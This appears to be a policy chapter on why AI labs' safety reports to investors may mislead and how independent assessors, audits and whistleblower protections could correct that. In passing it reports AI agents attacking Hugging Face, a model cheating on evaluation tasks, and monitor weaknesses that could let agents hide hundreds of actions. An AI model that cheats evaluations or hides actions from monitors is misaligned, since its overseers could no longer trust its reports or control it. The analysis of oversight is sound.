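Consider again the lab that ran 40,000 agent sessions in October, monitored 37,600 of them and had a six-hour outage. It could mislead its parent company in four ways:

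| Distortion | What the lab might report | What is wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The monitor ran all month." | It was off for six hours | The monitor's own log |
| Selective disclosure | "Staff reviewed 95 percent of alarms within a day." | True, but the lab leaves out the outage | A question about every outage |
| Favourable definition | "We monitored 98.7 percent of sessions." | The lab has excluded 1,900 laptop sessions | The same figure under last month's definition |
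| Not looking | "We know of no unmonitored contractor sessions." | The lab never asked the contractor for its logs | A question about how the lab searched |

Only the first statement is plainly false. The others could come from people who consider themselves honest, and they are harder to punish, even though some state laws ban misleading statements as well as false ones.

California's suit against OpenAI, which the company disputes, may involve the first two kinds. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how closely it monitored its models. If the two tallies of lost-control cases are comparable, disclosing 27 of more than 80 was selective.

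### Should silence count as bad news?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that companies can't gain by hiding bad news, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the reasoning. The company with the best news discloses it, so silence shows that a company doesn't have the best news. The company with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose too, and so on.

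Suppose four labs monitor 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent of their agent sessions. An investor who hears nothing would guess the average, 60 percent, so the 90 percent lab publishes its figure. The average of the other three is 50, so the 70 percent lab publishes. The average of the last two is 40, so the 50 percent lab publishes. Only the 30 percent lab is left, and the investor can work out its figure even if it doesn't publish.

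The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that the investor can trust what the labs disclose, and that everybody knows the labs have the figures. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails without the last assumption. If four more labs have the same true rates, 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent, but have never measured them, they have nothing to publish, and the investor can't tell them from labs that are hiding their figures.

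If the labs that measured 50 and 30 percent also stay silent, six labs are silent, and their true rates average about 53 percent. An investor who reasons correctly will therefore assume a rate of 53 percent for every silent lab. The labs that measured 90 and 70 percent still gain by publishing, but those at 50 and 30 percent do better by staying silent. The worst lab looks 23 points better than it is, and labs that really don't know their rates get a lower estimate as a result.

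Given these numbers, a lab still benefits from measuring its monitoring coverage, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, unless someone can demand its records. Before investing, an investor can require the lab to commit to measuring coverage every month, so that the lab can't claim not to know the figure. If the lab then doesn't report a figure, that suggests the result was bad.

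People may not treat silence as informative even when it is. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Investors in AI labs get very little feedback of this kind, because they rarely learn what a lab withheld.

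Labs can also have legitimate reasons to withhold information besides protecting commercial secrets. A lab might not know how its audience will react to a result. For example, a high score on a hacking test could please investors but alarm regulators.

### How much is a "pass" worth?

When a lab reports that a safeguard passed its test, the value of that result depends on how often the lab would have passed a safeguard that didn't work. Suppose an investor is 80 percent sure that a safeguard works, and a working safeguard passes its test 98 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such safeguards, 800 would work and 784 of those would pass.

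The other 200 are broken. A careful reporter passes 20 percent of them, or 40. Of that reporter's 824 passes, 784 are deserved, so a pass raises the investor's confidence to about 95 percent. A conflicted reporter who passes 80 percent of the broken ones gives 160 undeserved passes, so a pass raises confidence only to about 83 percent.

| Reporter | Broken safeguards passed | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
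|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 percent | 95 percent | 9 percent |
| Conflicted | 80 percent | 83 percent | 29 percent |

A pass from the conflicted reporter raises the probability that the safeguard works by only three percentage points. It would take eight independent passes like this to match one from the careful reporter, and reports from the same safety team wouldn't be independent. A fail is still very informative. The 29 percent in the table is probably too high, because someone who wants good news is unlikely to fail a safeguard that works.

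The 80 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real rate for AI labs. But economists have measured something very similar for polluting factories in India.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could check a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether the reports were true and whether different incentives would improve them.

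The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, compared with the $480 or so that other plants reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
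- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Many auditors had probably not taken the measurements at all, since plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

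Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. It also reduced pollution, most of all at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their managers expected the regulator to see the real numbers.

These results can replace the assumed rates in the belief calculation. About 44 percent of readings under the old system were really over the limit. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, they passed about 65 percent of violations under the old system and about 14 percent under the new one. A pass would therefore raise the same starting confidence of 80 percent to 86 percent under the old system and 97 percent under the new one.

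Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had changed the incentives. Finding better auditors therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement. The difference also suggests that much of the earlier misreporting was deliberate, though some psychologists think close ties to a client can bias even auditors who mean to be honest.

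The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat readings would help less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency.

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI labs, and so does rechecking a random share of the results. A parent company could recheck a fifth of its lab's monitoring figures each quarter and tie the pay of the people who compile them to accuracy, whether the figures are good or bad. Rechecking suits records that don't change, such as session logs. It would work less well for judgements about whether a model might deceive its developers, because there is no agreed way to test them a second time.

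The size of the effect may not carry over to AI labs. Gujarat's plants were small or medium-sized, and the auditors were outsiders with many possible clients. An AI lab's safety staff have only one employer, which could make them more cautious about reporting bad news, but they also work under closer public attention. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants severely, and about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. Accurate reports might change a lab's behaviour much less if bad ones had no consequences.

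### Audits of supplier factories

Large brands pay auditing companies to check working conditions at the factories that supply them, but these audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified it. Locked exits trapped some of the victims.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, or about 5.9 violations per audit instead of 6.5. They reported 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

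Audit teams also found about 0.14 more violations for each additional course their best-trained member had taken. Unannounced audits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Nobody randomly assigned who paid for each audit, and the researchers included that variable mainly to keep it from distorting their other results. They had no repeat inspections, so they measured what auditors reported rather than actual conditions in the factories. Interviews suggested that the brands usually decided who paid and that the decision didn't depend on a factory's record, which makes the 8 percent figure more believable.

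The effect is also much smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because the brands chose which factories to audit and remained important customers of the auditing company, regardless of who paid for the audits. For AI, the study suggests that a parent company should pay for checks on its lab from its own budget and change the people who do them. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a summary of a wider review by Short and Toffel, adds that auditors are more lenient when they hope to sell the client other services. An internal safety team is in a similar position if it depends on the research department for computing time.

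### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

Conflicts of interest can make even simple facts hard to establish. In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The team was responsible for assessing whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, as did many others.

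An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts overlap a good deal. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) notes that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, only whether those people still make up a team. In the original article, Constantin argued that no single team now had a view of all the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, although it had not said she was in charge of this work before the story appeared.

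OpenAI could plausibly have kept every important function and changed only the organisation chart, or broken up a group that could look at all the risks together while keeping its name. OpenAI had a reason to prefer the first description while it prepared to sell shares, and reporters had a reason to prefer the second because it made a better story. Constantin's outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

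The denial didn't reach everyone who had seen the report. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a software-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, records the disbanding as a fact. The database has a disclaimer that its entries are not the OECD's official views, but an investor searching it might miss this.

OpenAI's earlier reorganisations may have made the report easier to believe. In February, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had reassigned the seven members of another team, created in 2024 to promote its mission. Its writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, so readers could take that into account. OpenAI's spokespeople also have an obvious stake, as do unnamed sources, whose motives readers can't judge.

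A parent company could probably have settled the question within a week by asking who spent at least half their time on catastrophic risks on 1 July and on 1 September, whom they reported to, and who signed the overall risk assessment on each date. If the same 30 people were doing the same work under one manager, the word "disbanded" would be misleading. If only 12 remained and nobody signed the overall assessment, the denial would be misleading. Outsiders don't have these records, so they can only compare one description with another.

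### Changing what people gain from reporting

The simplest way to protect safety staff is to have them report to someone who isn't responsible for launches. OpenAI's merger of research and safety in July appears to have done the opposite. Merging them can make sense, since safety researchers who work beside model developers may spot problems sooner. A lab could keep the two teams together for daily work and still have a board committee set the head of safety's pay and control any decision to dismiss them.

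A separate reporting line does little good if the chief executive can overrule it without anyone noticing. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. The institute also could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. If a lab wants to keep such an override power, it could at least be required to report every use to the parent company's board within a day.

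Labs can also stop tying safety staff's bonuses to launch dates, but shares may matter far more than bonuses. A safety manager with $10 million of shares loses $500,000 if a bad report lowers the price by 5 percent, so removing a $50,000 launch bonus hardly reduces the incentive to avoid such a report. Requiring senior staff to keep their shares for several years would help more, because they would still own them when a hidden problem came to light. They would still want to avoid bad news this quarter, but they would have less to gain from delaying it.

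Penalties deter false statements only if the truth is likely to be discovered and the penalty is large enough to matter. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in August. Personal penalties for the officer who signs might deter more. But if the officer is punished only for false statements, the lab's lawyers will disclose as little as possible, so penalties need to be paired with specific questions.

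### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblowers can reveal all four distortions because they know what the lab left out as well as what it wrote. Suppose ten employees know that the monitor misses a large group of sessions. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. If whistleblower protection raises each person's chance to 20 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to about 89 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because people often wait for someone else to go first.

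Pay in shares can discourage employees from speaking up, even after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back such shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements.

The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably well, but considered that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. The institute also found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai and advised Alibaba Cloud to set one up.

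California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. A parent company's safety committee isn't clearly on that list. The parent should therefore require the lab to extend the same protection to anyone who writes to the committee, including contractors' staff.

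Parent companies could also interview safety staff who leave. According to ETV Bharat, Heidecke, OpenAI's ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and its chief futurist Joshua Achiam had all recently left by August. Some former employees are bitter or mistaken, so the committee should check what they say against records. Some may also still own shares, which would give them the same reason to keep quiet as those who stayed.

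### Don't owners want the truth?

A parent company that owns most of a lab has a strong financial reason to want accurate safety reports, because it would pay for much of the damage from a disaster and can't prevent one it doesn't know about. Owners might therefore seem to need no special safeguards against overly favorable reports. The study by Short and colleagues fits this view, since auditors reported more violations when the brands whose reputations were at risk paid them.

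An owner may want to know how risky a launch is without wanting others to know. Suppose a launch would earn the owner $2 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The owner can lose no more than its $100 billion stake, so its expected loss is $1 billion, while the expected harm to everyone is $5 billion. Even an owner who knew the exact risk would expect to gain from launching, and would have a strong reason not to publish the 1 percent figure.

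The argument also depends on how long the owner plans to keep the shares. An owner who will hold them for ten years wants to hear about a weak safeguard now, but one who plans to sell soon would get a better price if the news came out after the sale, though securities law may punish a seller who knew. Minority investors should therefore find out when the other shareholders can sell before taking reassurance from those shareholders' financial stake.

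## How independent are outside assessors?

An outside assessor has no launch to protect and usually owns no shares in the lab, so its findings should be easier to believe than the lab's own. But it can't do much without the lab's models, records and staff, and the lab normally decides how much of these it gets. An assessor is independent to the extent that the lab can't influence what it finds or publishes. Five questions help an outsider judge this:

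- Who pays? An assessor that depends on a lab's fees puts its income at risk with every bad report.
- Who sets the scope? A lab that picks the questions can keep an honest assessor away from its weak points.
- Who controls access? An assessor can't report on logs it never saw.
- Who approves publication? A lab with a veto can bury a finding or bargain over its wording.
- Who can end the work? An assessor will think twice about upsetting a lab that can send it home tomorrow.

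The table applies these tests to four arrangements from 2026, using the assessors' own statements and press reports.

| Test | METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Hugging Face investigation, August | Anthropic's programme, from September | OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR, with free computing from OpenAI | METR, with free computing from OpenAI | METR pays its own costs; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no fee; unclear for the other three |
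| Who sets the scope? | METR chose its tests | Limited dates and, critics say, a fixed list of questions | Broad for METR, narrow for newer assessors | Agreed with OpenAI in advance |
| Who controls access? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, though METR has nearly an employee's access | OpenAI, including access to staff |
| Who approves publication? | OpenAI | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | METR, after limited redactions; Anthropic for newer assessors | Varies; OpenAI can redact confidential material |
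| Who can end the work? | Not public; probably OpenAI | Not public; probably OpenAI | Not public; probably Anthropic | Not public; probably OpenAI |

### METR's reviews at OpenAI

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR says its post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the review as robust formal oversight.

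OpenAI allowed METR to publish unflattering findings. METR reported that the model tried to cheat more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. The cheating made the main result almost meaningless. By METR's usual method, the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, but counting successful cheating raised that task length to more than 270 hours.

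METR still concluded, partly from test scores OpenAI had supplied, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared several internal incidents. OpenAI's choice of what to share may therefore have mattered more than its right to approve the post.

OpenAI invited investigators onto its premises to examine the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work there. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning in late May.

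The original plan gave the investigators only two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. A month earlier, METR had argued that investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

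METR took no fee for the investigation, but OpenAI covered the team's use of AI models, worth about $400,000 at list prices.

Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. But they edited the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They also acknowledge that worry about deterring labs from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced some of their decisions. Readers can't detect softened wording the way they can see a marked redaction.

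Critics objected to the small team and the narrow questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also pointed out that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The objections seem fair, though the investigators disclosed most of these limits themselves and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

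A separate exercise had stricter publication terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary without the researchers being free to disclose the removal. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

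### Anthropic's terms

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded assessors, who work for an outside organization but are based inside the lab with continuing access to some internal systems. Within a week, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as the first. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic promised Faculty access "comparable to an employee's" but had not settled the details (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*).

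The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter saying that independent assessors should have no other significant business with the labs and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture may struggle to meet the first condition, because it also earns money by helping companies adopt AI. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic later gave freedom from a lab's funding as an example of independence. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic paying Accenture.

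Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded assessors could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said assessors it already knew would control their methods and conclusions, but that it would keep the right to approve reports by new assessors. OpenAI said it only wanted to redact confidential information, and that assessors could disclose major redactions.

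On 15 October, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto METR's findings, NDTV reports, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*).

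Assessors in the highest of three tiers have these rights, and METR was the only one in that tier. Assessors in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An investor who reads that Anthropic has independent assessors should therefore ask which tier the report's assessor was in.

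Even a limited right to redact can matter a great deal. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### What OpenAI's embedded assessors may do

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

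| Assessor | Task | What it may see | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for four months | Staff on a list that OpenAI approves; others on request | Two reports, with OpenAI's redactions |
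| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Samples of the model at different stages, plus training and monitoring records from that run | Not clear | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents, for six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
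| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Not clear | Some lessons; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has negotiated useful protections. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it wasn't able to assess. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run and access that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI concedes that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

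Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee who isn't on the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees who aren't on the list therefore can't raise concerns with Apollo privately.

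Several researchers said these terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work. The blogger thezvi added that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but welcomed the programme as a voluntary first step.

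OpenAI said that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code and monitoring systems among the things assessors may receive.

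The critics are right about the promise, because an ordinary employee would have Slack and could talk to colleagues who weren't on an approved list. But limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question. Apollo might learn a lot about whether OpenAI's training rewarded deception without reading anyone's messages. For a parent company that wants to know whether the lab keeps its safety promises, the lack of an assessment of OpenAI's practices matters more than the lack of Slack access.

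### Three dismissals and the willingness to talk

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but it has not published the details. It did not link the dismissals to contact with METR or to the attack.

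The three dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press or doing anything improper with METR. They also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside assessors less access.

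Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence OpenAI relied on. A company is entitled to punish real breaches of confidentiality, and it may have good reasons not to discuss employees in public. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could lead other staff to say as little as possible to METR, because an engineer who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure which conversations are safe.

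That would limit even an assessor with excellent access. Suppose 200 people work on a lab's agents, and three of them know that the monitor misses a large group of sessions. Nobody has written this down. An assessor who interviews people at random has the following chance of hearing about it:

| Interviews | All three would tell | Each has a 50 percent chance of telling | Each has a 10 percent chance of telling |
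|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 percent | 7 percent | 1 percent |
| 60 | 66 percent | 39 percent | 9 percent |

An assessor is less likely to find a problem by interviewing sixty frightened staff than by interviewing ten who speak freely. If the lab chooses the ten, the chance of finding it could be lower still.

Labs could reassure staff by giving them a written list of subjects they may always discuss with an assessor, and by promising not to punish honest mistakes about what is confidential. Legal protection is less certain, because the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 doesn't clearly cover disclosures to outside assessors. A parent company could make protecting staff who talk to assessors a condition of the lab's budget, and require its safety committee's approval before the lab dismisses anyone who has recently worked with one.

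### Dependence without payment

An assessor can refuse a lab's money and still depend on the lab. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments and says it takes no donations from employees of the leading labs, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. It could probably pay for this itself. In August it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months (METR's *Updates*), and the $400,000 of computing for the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1 percent of that. But METR also depends on the labs for their internal records, which it can't buy elsewhere.

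Labs often give assessors free access on terms that the labs can change. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for safety researchers testing unreleased models, made that access "subject to change, interruption, and cancellation". METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships influenced what it published about its pilot with four labs. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

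The prospect of future work can matter more to an assessor than the current fee. OpenAI pays some assessors in money or subsidised computing and says the payment never depends on the result, according to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. But suppose an assessor earns $500,000 for each yearly review, and the lab normally renews the contract with a probability of 90 percent. The assessor can then expect nine more reviews. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50 percent, that number falls to five, and the assessor loses $2 million in expected fees, four times its fee for the report. An unpaid assessor with the same renewal odds could expect four fewer chances to examine the lab.

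Some assessors also have other business interests. Apollo has become a public benefit corporation and sells a tool for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research's *About Apollo*). Its work for OpenAI includes judging whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect misbehaviour, so it could have a commercial reason to be harsh, to advertise its product, or lenient, to help sell it to OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI considered offering more than $5 billion to buy Goodfire, another assessor, and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though OpenAI could try again.

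People also move between labs and assessors. Balesni worked at Apollo before he joined OpenAI. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence from Anthropic because of its ties to the company's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and someone who has worked inside a lab knows where to look for problems. But an assessor who hopes for a job at the lab may soften their criticism, so it would be sensible to bar assessors from joining a lab for about a year after they examine it.

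None of this proves that assessors have gone easy on the labs. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey the report relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the best access of any outside assessor. Labs evidently don't always punish criticism, though METR is well known and might be harder to drop than a small firm.

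### Pooled funding, assigned assessors, fixed terms and a register

Pooled funding would weaken the link between a lab and the assessor's income. Labs would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and an independent body would pay the assessors. Anthropic says it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). His institute, AVERI, refuses cash from the leading labs but accepts computing credits from several of them. Pooled funding would do little to reduce assessors' dependence on labs for access, as METR's position shows.

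If a third party assigned the assessors, labs couldn't choose lenient ones. Random assignment was part of a package of changes that sharply reduced false reports in Gujarat. Developers in Illinois, by contrast, will hire their own auditors. The main difficulty for AI is that few organisations have the skills to do the assessments. The labs have also discussed barring assessors embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but leave fewer assessors to assign.

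Fixed terms limit a lab's power to end an assessor's work. If the lab could break a three-year agreement only for a stated cause, such as a security breach, it could not drop the assessor over a harsh first-year report until the agreement came up for renewal. But assessors might grow too comfortable with the people they examine, as returning auditors may have done at the supplier factories. A single term without renewal would avoid both this risk and the pressure to win renewal, but the lab would lose the assessor just as it was getting to know the lab.

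A public register would be the cheapest option to start. It could list each assessment when it begins, with its terms for payment, scope, access and publication, and later record whether the assessment finished. A lab could no longer drop out silently, as any company in METR's pilot could have. Investors could see how independent an assessor was before they relied on its report, though the register wouldn't make any assessor more independent. Anthropic and OpenAI have already disclosed many of these terms, so they would have little reason to refuse.

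These measures would work best together. Of the four, only assignment and fixed terms would much reduce a lab's power over an assessor that takes no money, and neither would guarantee that the assessor saw the right records. Guaranteeing this would require a contract or a law that sets minimum access.

### Reading an assessor's report

An investor should read the terms of an assessment before its findings. As with a lab's own reports, criticism is stronger evidence than praise, and praise applies only to what the assessor examined. If Apollo finds no sign of deception in the records OpenAI selected, the investor can be somewhat more confident about those records but learns little about agents whose work isn't in them.

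When the lab controls redactions, a report that mentions no weakness may have had one removed. If the assessor states in the report that nothing important is missing, the investor can rely on that statement about as much as on the assessor's reputation. If the assessor wasn't free to mention redactions, as in the test of OpenAI's monitoring, the absence of a reported weakness is little evidence that none exists.

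A parent company can learn more by asking for the full version of an assessor's report. The OpenAI Foundation could presumably obtain the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring, while a minority investor such as Microsoft would need a contractual right to it. The parent should also ask the assessor for a list of the records and interviews it requested but didn't get. A lab may have good reasons for refusing two requests out of 50, but if it refused every request about the same system, the parent should send its own auditors to examine that system.
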